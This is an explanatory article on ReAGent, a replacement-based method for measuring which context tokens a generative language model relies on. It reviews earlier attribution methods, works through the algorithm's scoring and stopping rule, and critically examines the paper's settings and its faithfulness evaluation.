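# ReAGent: measuring which context tokens a generative language model relies on by replacing them

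## How token importance was measured before 2024

ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator) estimates how much each word of a text contributed to a language model's choice of the next word. It replaces words with plausible substitutes and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Zhao and Shan of the University of Sheffield introduced the method in *ReAGent* (2024), building on more than a decade of work on simpler systems.

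A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the context, meaning all the tokens so far, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* by Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) gives an example in which the context mentions a flight landing in Japan, then describes a dream about a grandmother, and ends with the traveller staying in "the capital". GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Tokyo" whether or not the context includes the dream.

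Feature attribution gives each context token a score for its influence on such a prediction. For the target token "Tokyo", people would expect high scores for "Japan" and "capital" and low ones for the grandmother, because those are the words they would rely on themselves, but the model may have relied on something else. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they could recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

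Human approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful to the model, and there are no known correct importance scores to compare against, so researchers mostly use erasure. They remove the highest-scoring tokens and check whether the prediction changes sharply (comprehensiveness), or keep only those tokens and check whether it stays about the same (sufficiency).

### Gradients, attention and occlusion

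A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, so the target's probability has a gradient with respect to each number. Input×Gradient multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token. In a linear model, the gradient is the input's coefficient, and coefficient times value is exactly what the input contributes. Neural networks are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a simple function for which this reasoning fails. The function equals *x* between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so Input×Gradient gives *x* a score of zero, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output.

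Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline *x′* (for text, an all-zero embedding) and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Each explanation requires 20 to 300 gradient computations and, as with every gradient method, access to the model's weights.

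Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because a transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes them as it runs. At each layer, every position takes in information from other positions in proportion to these weights, in several parallel sets called heads. Anyone with access to the weights can average them over all layers and heads, or use the last layer alone, to get importance scores. But in higher layers, each position also holds information from other tokens, so its weight doesn't reflect its own token alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and compared its attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

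Abnar and Zuidema's correction, attention rollout, mixes each layer's weights equally with an identity matrix, to account for what each position carries forward unchanged, and then multiplies the matrices together from the bottom layer up. This raised the last-layer correlation to 0.71. The gain did not carry over well to a sentiment classifier, where rollout's correlation with gradient scores was only 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models where each position attends only to earlier ones, as in text generators, the first tokens collect extra attention, and rollout will favour them unless this is corrected. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout also ignores the model's output, so it cannot separate the reasons for "Tokyo" from the reasons for the runner-up. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a summary of exchange through attention, not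 as a record of what happens to the model's internal states.

Occlusion removes a token, runs the model again and records the change in the probability of the original answer, so it needs only the model's outputs. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces the technique to papers from 2008 and 2014. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to three networks that rated film reviews. For two of them, removing the word "masterpiece" harmed the predictions most. Some words had negative scores because removing them helped, as when one network judged a lukewarm review more accurately without the word "revelatory".

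LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), deletes random groups of words from the input and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the words' scores. LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them, with 5,000 copies in one of the paper's timing examples.

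### The trouble with deleted words

Occlusion and LIME both remove words, which leaves text unlike anything the model saw in training. The change in the model's output may therefore be due more to the gaps than to the missing words. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate this with a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes the label, so the word looks decisive. In a negative review, the same deletions don't change the label, so every word looks irrelevant. They similarly criticize gradients, which describe the effect of tiny shifts of an embedding to points that don't correspond to any word.

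Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the objection more carefully. They accept that replacing tokens causes the drop in a particular trained model's confidence, but question whether the drop reflects anything the model learned. For example, if a classifier was trained on single words, blanking out the word always leaves a lone placeholder that never occurred in training. The classifier's output for that placeholder depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, yet every importance score is measured against it. They propose adding texts with most tokens missing to the training data, which lowered accuracy by a modest 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Only someone able to retrain the model can use this solution.

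The alternative is to fill the hole. Masked language models such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa learn to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, so they can supply substitutes that fit. Harbecke and Alt proposed this in 2020, and so did Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Both estimate what the classifier would predict without word *i* by averaging over the words that could stand in its place:

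$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p_{\mathrm{BERT}}(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Both methods average the model's predictions over the candidate replacements, weighting each candidate by the probability BERT gives it. The word's score is the difference between the original prediction and this average, which Harbecke and Alt measure in probabilities and Kim and colleagues in log-odds. Because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less.

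Their opening example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank filler token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely changes the weighted average.

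On 500 film reviews, input marginalization gave sentiment-neutral words an average score of 0.053, while zero erasure gave them 0.175. Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-scoring words one by one with BERT's suggestions and measured the area under the falling probability curve, where a smaller area means better importance scores. The area was 0.497 for marginalization, 0.528 for zero erasure, and 0.517 for an "unknown word" token. Harbecke and Alt showed only that their scores differ from those of plain deletion, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.60 depending on the task, and acknowledged that no general way to evaluate explanations existed.

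### A test of the substitutes

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that BERT was helping to mark its own work, since Kim and colleagues had used it both to compute the scores and to judge them. They reran input marginalization against the simplest rival, deleting one word and leaving no filler. They used BERT-based classifiers on three datasets: film reviews of about 20 tokens, sentence pairs that may contradict each other (e-SNLI), and reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens (MultiRC). Of their six measures, two erase or replace the top-scoring words. Two more do the same throughout the training data and then retrain the classifier, so that strange-looking text can no longer explain a loss of accuracy. Another compares the scores with words that people highlighted, and the last randomizes the classifier's final layer to see whether the scores respond.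 The film reviews gave these results:

| Measure | Plain deletion | Input marginalization | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under curve, deleting top words | 0.424 | 0.473 | lower |
| Area under curve, replacing top words via BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 | lower |
| Accuracy after deleting top 10% and retraining | 74.6% | 76.2% | lower |
| Overlap with human highlights (F1) | 0.534 | 0.519 | higher |
| Scores that change sign when the classifier is randomized | 71.4% | 62.3% | higher |

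The top two rows confirm the suspicion, since each method scores best under the measure that damages text the same way the method does. The pattern held when RoBERTa supplied the substitutes. Pham and colleagues add that the bias extends in principle to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Zhao and Shan later used softened versions of these two measures to test ReAGent.

The other rows in the table deserve different weights. The methods nearly tied in the retraining test, where only one of six comparisons, the one in the table, reached statistical significance. Human highlights measure plausibility, so deletion's advantage on that test is weak evidence of faithfulness, even on the long passages, where deletion recovered 29% of the highlighted tokens and marginalization recovered 6%. The randomization result is more damaging because scores that describe a classifier should change when the classifier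 changes.

Pham and colleagues trace that result to a flaw in the formula. The masked model often restores the original word. If BERT gives that word a probability of *q*, then a share *q* of the average is identical to the original prediction, and the word's score, in plain probabilities, cannot exceed 1 − *q*. BERT's most probable word matched the original for 49% of tokens in the film reviews, 59% in the sentence pairs and 65% in the long passages. In those cases, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86, so the maximum score was typically about 0.19 or less. In "hot air balloons", each word is almost certain given the other two, so all three score near zero no matter how the classifier uses them. The same error would be likely in a context that names Japan twice, since BERT could probably predict either mention from the other.

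Deleting one token also did little damage for realistic substitutes to repair, since it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. LIME's copies lack about half their words, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, the scores improved under every retraining test. For example, removing the top 30% of words lowered accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. Agreement with human highlights did not improve. The LIME result is the more relevant precedent for ReAGent, which replaces many tokens at a time, though it comes from classifiers and not from models that write text.

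### From one label to a whole text

A classifier makes one prediction, which can be explained with one score per input token. A generative model makes a new prediction for every token it generates, so each generated token needs its own set of scores. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) describe the result as a matrix with a row for each input token and a column for each generated one. The input also grows, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. Occlusion on a 200-token prompt with a 50-token answer would take about 11,000 extra model runs.

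The software toolkit Inseq already applied occlusion and LIME to text generators, although researchers had designed both methods for classifiers. Both are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only a model's inputs and output probabilities. Zhao and Shan write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet proposed a model-agnostic attribution method for generative models, but this holds only if it refers to methods designed for those models.

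Vafa and colleagues had built a method for generation from the start. They look for the smallest set of context tokens from which the model would still predict the same next token. Checking every subset is hopeless (a 36-token context has some 69 billion), so they search greedily:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining context token in turn, and keep the one that raises the target's probability most.
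3. Stop once the target is the model's most probable prediction.

In their illustration, the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13, while adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so "loud" is the next token added to the set.

The search uses no gradients or attention weights, but it feeds the model fragments, which brings back the unnatural-input problem. When GPT-2 receives only the word "the", at any position in a sequence except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. Vafa and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on contexts with randomly chosen words missing. Hase and colleagues independently arrived at an equivalent remedy.

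Zhao and Shan object that the method only identifies whether a token is in the set. The order in which tokens enter does provide a rough ranking, but tokens left outside get no score. They also object to the fine-tuning, which they consider prohibitive for large models. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a single graphics processor and found no loss of performance on complete texts. However, a fine-tuned model that performs as well as the original may still rely on different words, so explaining its predictions may not explain the original's.

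## The algorithm published in February 2024

ReAGent leaves the model unchanged and works in rounds. In each round, it replaces a random part of the context and attributes any fall in the target token's probability to all the replaced tokens, so one round cannot show which of them mattered. Over many rounds, however, replacing an important token should coincide with large falls more often than replacing an unimportant one.

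### One round of replacement

The software gives each context token a random starting score and records the target's probability given the original context. Each round then has four steps:

1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts in their positions.
3. Run the model on the altered context and compute Δp, the target's original probability minus its new one.
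4. Add an amount *u*, which depends on Δp, to the score of each replaced token, and subtract it from the score of every other token.

If "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.7 after the original text and 0.2 after the altered text, Δp is 0.5. Sometimes the substitutes make the target more likely. Δp and *u* are then negative, so the replaced tokens lose score and the others gain. The formula for *u* is

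$$u = \operatorname{logit}\left(\frac{1+\Delta p}{2}\right) = \ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

The logit of a number *x* between 0 and 1 is ln(*x*/(1−*x*)). Since Δp lies between −1 and 1, adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1. When the probability does not change, *u* is 0. A fall of 0.1 gives 0.20, a fall of 0.5 gives 1.10 and a fall of 0.9 gives 2.94, so large falls count disproportionately more.

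A softmax function turns the running scores *s* into positive importance scores that add up to 1:

$$S_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ReAGent randomly selects a new set of tokens to replace in each round. Despite the word "recursive" in its name, it uses the current scores only to decide whether to stop.

Replacing tokens in groups has an advantage over occlusion when a context repeats information. If a text names Japan twice, the model can still use one mention when the other is removed, so occlusion may rate both as unimportant. ReAGent replaces both mentions together in about 9% of its rounds, and the probability of "Tokyo" can then fall.

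### When the loop stops

Before each round, the software replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and runs the model on the result. If the target is still among the three most probable next tokens, the loop ends. This sufficiency test is more lenient than the one in the search by Vafa and colleagues, which requires the target to be the most probable.

The test can also pass by luck. In the pseudocode, the first test comes before the first round, when the scores are still random. A model may predict a common word such as "the" from almost any part of the context, so the loop can end immediately and return its random starting scores. Later checks each use a new set of scores and substitutes, so a long run has many chances to pass. If each check independently had a 1% chance of passing, a run of 100 checks would have a 63% chance of passing at least one.

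To reduce the effect of random selection, Zhao and Shan run the whole loop three times with different random seeds. They average the importance scores from the runs that stop before reaching a maximum number of rounds. The average run took between 108 and 364 rounds, depending on the model being explained. For five of the six models, the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that most runs were short and a few were very long.

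Zhao and Shan say that using only ordinary model runs, without gradients, minimizes both memory and computation. The memory saving is plausible because gradient methods must store intermediate results, but the claim about computation is harder to accept. Each round needs one model run to find Δp and another for the stopping test. For the medium-sized GPT-2, which averaged 244 rounds, three repetitions take about 1,500 model runs per generated token, whereas occlusion needs 37 for a context of 36 tokens.

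### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A context has ten tokens, including "Japan", and all the scores start at zero for simplicity. Round 1 replaces "Japan" and two other tokens, *a* and *b*. The probability of "Tokyo" falls by 0.5, so *u* is 1.10. Round 2 replaces *b*, *c* and *d*, and the probability falls by 0.1, so *u* is 0.20.

| Token | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 | Importance after round 2 |
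|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.10 | 0.90 | 23% |
| *a* | 1.10 | 0.90 | 23% |
| *b* | 1.10 | 1.30 | 34% |
| *c* and *d* | −1.10 | −0.90 | 4% each |
| The other five | −1.10 | −1.30 | 2.5% each |

Token *b* is now ahead of "Japan", although it may have contributed nothing to either fall in probability. It was replaced in both rounds, and in round 1 ReAGent gave all three replaced tokens the same credit. If round 3 replaces "Japan", *c* and a token not selected in either earlier round, and the probability falls by 0.5 again, "Japan" rises to 62% and *b* drops to 10%. ReAGent needs many such rounds to separate the effects of tokens that it happened to replace together.

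### What the scores add up to

Zhao and Shan leave the update as an addition for some tokens and a subtraction for the rest, but the equations have a simpler equivalent. Let *uₙ* be the update in round *n*, and *Rₙ* the set of tokens replaced in that round. A token's running score is its starting score, plus *uₙ* for every round that replaced it, minus *uₙ* for every round that kept it. This is the same as subtracting *uₙ* in every round and adding it back twice whenever the round replaced the token:

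$$s_i = s_i^{(0)} + 2\sum_{n:\, i \in R_n} u_n - \sum_n u_n$$

The last sum is the same for all tokens. Softmax gives the same result when every score shifts by the same amount, so that sum drops out:

$$S_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(s_i^{(0)} + 2\sum_{n:\, i \in R_n} \ln\frac{1+\Delta p_n}{1-\Delta p_n}\right)$$

Subtracting from the kept tokens therefore adds no information, because leaving them alone and doubling the update to the replaced tokens would give the same scores. Each round multiplies the weight of the replaced tokens, relative to the kept tokens, by ((1+Δp)/(1−Δp))², which is 9 when the probability falls by 0.5 and about 1.5 when it falls by 0.1.

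The formula adds up the updates instead of averaging them, so a token gains from being replaced in more rounds. Suppose every round lowers the target's probability by 0.1, whichever tokens the software replaces. All the tokens are then equally important, and after 100 rounds the software will have replaced each about 30 times. But a token that it happened to replace 35 times would be scored as about seven times as important as one that it replaced 30 times. Averaging three runs reduces this error but does not remove it.

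Scores also become more concentrated as rounds accumulate. If the average update is 0.1 higher in rounds that replace "Japan" than in rounds that replace "grandmother", the gap between their running scores grows by an average of 0.06 per round. The typical ratio between their importance scores is 1.8 to 1 after 10 rounds and about 400 to 1 after 100. The model's reliance on the two words has not changed, so the stopping rule partly determines how concentrated the scores are. Longer runs still make the ranking more reliable, because the effect of uneven selection grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

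The model's confidence also affects the scores, since a probability cannot fall by more than its original value. A round can multiply the weight of the replaced tokens by at most 1.2 if the target's probability starts at 0.05, but by up to about 1,500 if it starts at 0.95. A sharp set of scores for one generated word and a flat set for the next may therefore reflect how probable each word was rather than how many context tokens the model used. For these reasons, it is safer to read ReAGent's output as a ranking than as percentages of influence.

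### Settings in the paper and in Inseq

Zhao and Shan give the limit on the number of rounds as 1,000 in their implementation details, 3,000 in their description of the main results, and 5,000 in a footnote on alternative substitutes. The table that accompanies the footnote gives the limit as 3,000, but some of its averages are above 4,000, so the 5,000 limit must have applied there.

The accounts of the stopping rule also conflict. As defined, the rule replaces the least important 70% of tokens, so in a 36-token context it replaces about 25 and keeps 11. The description of the main results mentions the "top five unimportant tokens", which taken literally means replacing five tokens and keeping 31, a far easier test to pass. Another passage gives a number between five and eight as the size of the "rationale", the set of important tokens. With five, that would mean keeping five tokens and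 replacing 31. These settings are not interchangeable, because the stopping rule affects how concentrated the scores become. The recommended share of tokens to replace in each round is also unclear, because one sentence recommends both 0.1 and 0.3. The main results use 0.3.

The Inseq toolkit has included ReAGent since April 2024, when its maintainers merged code that Zhao had helped to write. By default, Inseq keeps the five highest-scoring tokens and replaces the rest, which resolves the ambiguity about the five tokens, at least for that version. Users can keep a proportion of the tokens instead of a fixed number. Also by default, the software checks whether the target is among the top three predictions, replaces 30% of the tokens in each round, and runs at most 3,000 rounds. It has no setting for the three repeated runs, but it performs 16 probes in parallel. Users can change the number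 of probes but not the model that supplies the substitutes.

The Inseq v0.6.0 release notes recommend ReAGent as a way to avoid the unnatural inputs that occlusion creates when it replaces tokens with zeros. They say ReAGent replaces "salient" tokens, but the published loop selects tokens at random.

Inseq's version of ReAGent does not support custom attribution targets, which the toolkit offers for other methods. Inseq normally attributes the probability of the next token, but *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* explains that users can substitute another quantity, such as the difference between two candidates' probabilities. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about stopping a dog from doing something. Comparing "barking" with "crying" isolates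 the influence of "dog", because both words fit the grammar equally well. Without custom targets, ReAGent in Inseq can show which context tokens made "Tokyo" likely, but not which made it more likely than "Kyoto".

Sarti and colleagues also list ReAGent, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, among the methods that cannot score intermediate layers. Inseq requires a model loaded through the Hugging Face software library, so someone with access only to a commercial interface would have to write a separate implementation. Sarti and colleagues were still updating the toolkit in March 2026, when they released version 0.7.1.

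### Access and substitutes

The algorithm needs the target's probability after every replacement, but not the model's weights. Zhao and Shan mention that OpenAI's interface may provide probabilities while keeping the weights private. Other commercial interfaces return only text, or report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. In the second case, the target can drop off the list in the very rounds where replacing tokens has the greatest effect. The interface must also let users alter the answer so far and have the model continue from it.

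RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer contexts have to pass through it in pieces. It may also split text into tokens differently from the model under study. The six models Zhao and Shan studied use essentially the same tokenization as RoBERTa, because all of them adopted GPT-2's scheme, but many newer models have their own. When the tokenizations differ, one of the model's tokens may correspond to several RoBERTa tokens or to part of one. Software then has to match the two versions of the text, and a substitution can change the length of the context.

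Substitutes for different positions may also not fit together, because RoBERTa estimates the probable words for each gap separately. If both words of "New York" are missing, it could predict "Los" for the first and "Francisco" for the second. ReAGent's altered texts can therefore be unnatural, though they are probably still more natural than texts with holes in them.

Pham and colleagues found that the masked model in input marginalization often restores the original word. ReAGent may have the same problem, because Zhao and Shan do not specify that it excludes the original word from the substitutes. A round could then count "Japan" as replaced when the text still contains it, and credit the token only with the effect of the other replacements. If RoBERTa restored "Japan" in 80% of the rounds that selected it, only the remaining 20% would measure its influence. An important but predictable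 word could therefore rank below a less important word that RoBERTa rarely guesses. Hiding 30% of the context at once should make restoration less common than hiding a single word, because it leaves RoBERTa fewer clues.

### Which question the scores answer

Once a model has generated its first token, the context includes its own output, and ReAGent scores that output along with the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that these scores are easy to misread, and lists ReAGent among the methods that leave implicit what their scores explain. Nguyen proposes that every set of scores come with a "contract" specifying the output and the quantity to explain, how the model generates text, what the analysis keeps fixed, and which tokens can receive scores. In ReAGent, the quantity is the next token's probability, nothing stays fixed, and every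 context token can receive a score. The scores therefore explain a single prediction, by showing which of the available tokens helped the model make it.

That differs from asking which part of the prompt accounts for the answer. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", the words "Le chien est" help by showing what kind of word comes next, but the meaning comes from "black". High scores for the French words would correctly describe how the model predicted "noir" but would mislead a reader who wants to know which part of the prompt accounts for it.

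Nguyen calls this confusion the self-attribution fallacy and describes how it could mislead someone investigating a false statement in a summary. If the summary's own earlier words score highest, the investigator may conclude that the source document was not responsible. But finding a passage that contributed to the error requires comparing different parts of the document while keeping the summary fixed, and the scores do not provide that comparison.

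To see how much the choice matters, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the OLMoE model as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Nguyen then kept the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. These figures may differ for ReAGent, but its scores can be misread in the same way.

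A small change would adapt ReAGent to the narrower question. The method would replace only prompt tokens and apply the softmax and the stopping rule to those tokens alone. Explaining a whole answer would be harder. If a model gives each of 16 tokens a probability of 0.8, the complete answer has a probability of about 0.03, so Δp cannot exceed about 0.03 and every positive update is tiny. Log-probabilities would avoid the tiny values, but their differences can fall outside the range from −1 to 1 that ReAGent's formula accepts. They could also change the ranking. In Nguyen's experiment, rankings based on probability and log-probability for the same token had a correlation of only 0.47.

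## The authors' tests against gradient and attention methods

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six public models. Three are GPT models, namely two sizes of GPT-2 (354 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and EleutherAI's GPT-J (6 billion). The other three are from Meta's OPT family and have 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The largest is OPT-6.7B-Erebus, a version of Meta's model that the KoboldAI community trained further. The training data for the Erebus series is adult fiction, according to the model card for a larger version, KoboldAI's *OPT 13B*. Differences between the largest OPT model and the two smaller ones may therefore be due to this further training as well as to size.

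Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, attention averaged over all layers, last-layer attention, attention rollout, LIME, and Gradient SHAP, which takes gradients at random points between the input and a set of baseline inputs. They did not include plain occlusion, although it was available in the Inseq toolkit, which they used to run LIME and the gradient methods.

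### Three sets of prompts

The flight to Japan example comes from Long-Range Agreement (LongRA), a set of templates by Vafa and colleagues. Each prompt contains one word of a related pair, such as a country and its capital, followed by a distractor sentence, and stops where the other word should come. For each model, Zhao and Shan kept only the prompts where the prediction was the same with and without the distractor. This left 37 to 149 prompts, averaging 36 tokens in length.

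*TellMeWhy* (Lal, Chambers and colleagues, 2021) contains more than 30,000 questions about why characters in short stories act as they do. Zhao and Shan sampled 200 of them. In one story, Joe rips his backpack and buys another at Office Depot, and the question is why he needed a new one. For a third of the questions in the full dataset, the story does not contain the answer, but this matters little here because attribution explains the model's prediction whether or not it is correct.

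It is unclear exactly which texts Zhao and Shan used for their third dataset, WikiBio. They describe 238 prompts made from the first two sentences of Wikipedia biographies, which the model has to continue. One is about Rudy Fernandez, a labor leader from San Antonio. But the setup follows *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), for which GPT-3 wrote 238 passages, mostly about people in WikiBio, so the prompts may be GPT-3's text and not Wikipedia's. Zhao and Shan also give an example about the video game Super Mario Land, and label the full results "Wikitext", the name of a different collection of Wikipedia articles.

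On LongRA, they evaluated the scores for one target token per prompt. On the other two datasets, they evaluated every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

### Soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Ordinary sufficiency and comprehensiveness keep or remove a fixed number of top-scoring tokens, so they ignore how far apart the scores are. Zhao had already helped to design an alternative. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set randomly chosen numbers inside each token's embedding to zero, with probabilities that depend on the token's importance score:

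- Normalized soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) keeps each number with a probability equal to the score. It is high if the model's prediction stays close to the original.
- Normalized soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) removes each number with that probability. It is high if the prediction changes a lot.

A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers in the first test and loses about 90% in the second. Both measures compare the resulting change with the change caused by an all-zero input.

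Zhao and Aletras worked with classifiers and measured the fall in the predicted label's probability. When Zhao and Shan tried the same with text generators, they found the probability of a single token too sensitive, because it is one of many thousands in the vocabulary. They switched to the Hellinger distance, which compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities before and after the change:

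$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible token in common. Suppose the model originally gives "Tokyo" 0.7, "Kyoto" 0.2 and "home" 0.1, and the altered input changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The distance is 0.43. Writing *H₀* for the distance produced by the all-zero input, the measures become

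$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

If *H₀* is 0.8, keeping the important parts gives a distance of 0.6 and removing them gives 0.2, then both measures equal 0.25.

With this change, the test measures something other than the quantity ReAGent explains. If "Tokyo" stays at 0.7 while the other 0.3 all moves from "Kyoto" to "home", the Hellinger distance is 0.55, more than in the example where "Tokyo" collapsed, but ReAGent's Δp is zero. A context token that affects only the probabilities of the runners-up can therefore count as important in the evaluation even though ReAGent treats it as irrelevant.

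The measures had only modest support. Zhao and Aletras paired real importance scores with random ones for the same text and counted how often each measure rated the real ones higher. Across four classification datasets and five attribution methods, Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of pairs and Soft-NS in 46.2%, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for the ordinary versions. Chance would give 50%. The measures may be better than these percentages suggest, because some of the real scores may have been no better than random and a tie counts as a failure. They are still weak evidence for ranking methods that score close together, and Huang and Chan later identified a bias that depends on a method's average score in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

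### Dividing by a random baseline

Zhao and Shan divide Soft-NS and Soft-NC by their values for a random baseline, which assigns random importance scores, and report the natural logarithm of each ratio. Zero therefore means no better than random, 1 means about 2.7 times the baseline, and 5 means about 150 times. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the same division without the logarithm, so its scores equal 1 when a method does no better than random.

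In the README file of their code repository, casszhao/ReAGent, Zhao and Shan give an example with five consecutive target tokens:

| Target token | Soft-NS | Soft-NS, random | Soft-NC | Soft-NC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| , | 0.255 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| and | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| was | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| released | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
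| **Log of the ratio** | **4.299** | | **−0.309** | |

The Soft-NS values add up to 0.290 and the random baseline values to 0.004. The ratio is about 73, and its natural logarithm is about 4.3. The entire denominator comes from one token. If that token's baseline value had been 0.04, which is still small, the result would have been about 2. If it had been zero like the others, the result would have been undefined. The numerator is also fragile, since the comma supplies 88% of it.

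In absolute terms, the average Soft-NS is only 0.058, so the kept parts of the text brought the model's predictions about 6% of the way from the all-zero input back to the original. On Soft-NC, the same importance scores did worse than random. The main results are steadier because they average over many more tokens, but a large logarithm can still come from dividing one small number by a much smaller one.

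Concentrated scores may also have an advantage over the random baseline. ReAGent's scores add up to 1, so in a 36-token context Soft-NC removes only about 3% of all the embedding numbers. If one token has nearly all the importance, most of the removed numbers come from that token, and it disappears almost completely. Evenly spread importance removes about 3% of each token's numbers, which may hardly affect the model. Deleting even an unimportant token could therefore affect the model more than removing a little of every token. If the random scores also add up to 1 and are fairly even, that would explain why the random Soft-NC values in the README are so low. Shuffling ReAGent's scores among the tokens would have given a baseline with the same concentration.

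### The results

These are the averages over the six models, as logarithms of the ratio to random:

| Method | LongRA, Soft-NC | TellMeWhy, Soft-NC | WikiBio, Soft-NC | LongRA, Soft-NS | TellMeWhy, Soft-NS | WikiBio, Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
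| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

ReAGent has the highest average in every column. Its lead is largest on LongRA, where its Soft-NC of 5.40 corresponds to about 220 times the random baseline, compared with 6.5 times for Integrated Gradients. On WikiBio it scores only slightly higher than LIME. When Zhao and Shan average over datasets instead, with a separate column for each model, ReAGent comes first in all but Soft-NS on GPT-J. It therefore ranks first in 17 of the 18 averages across both sets.

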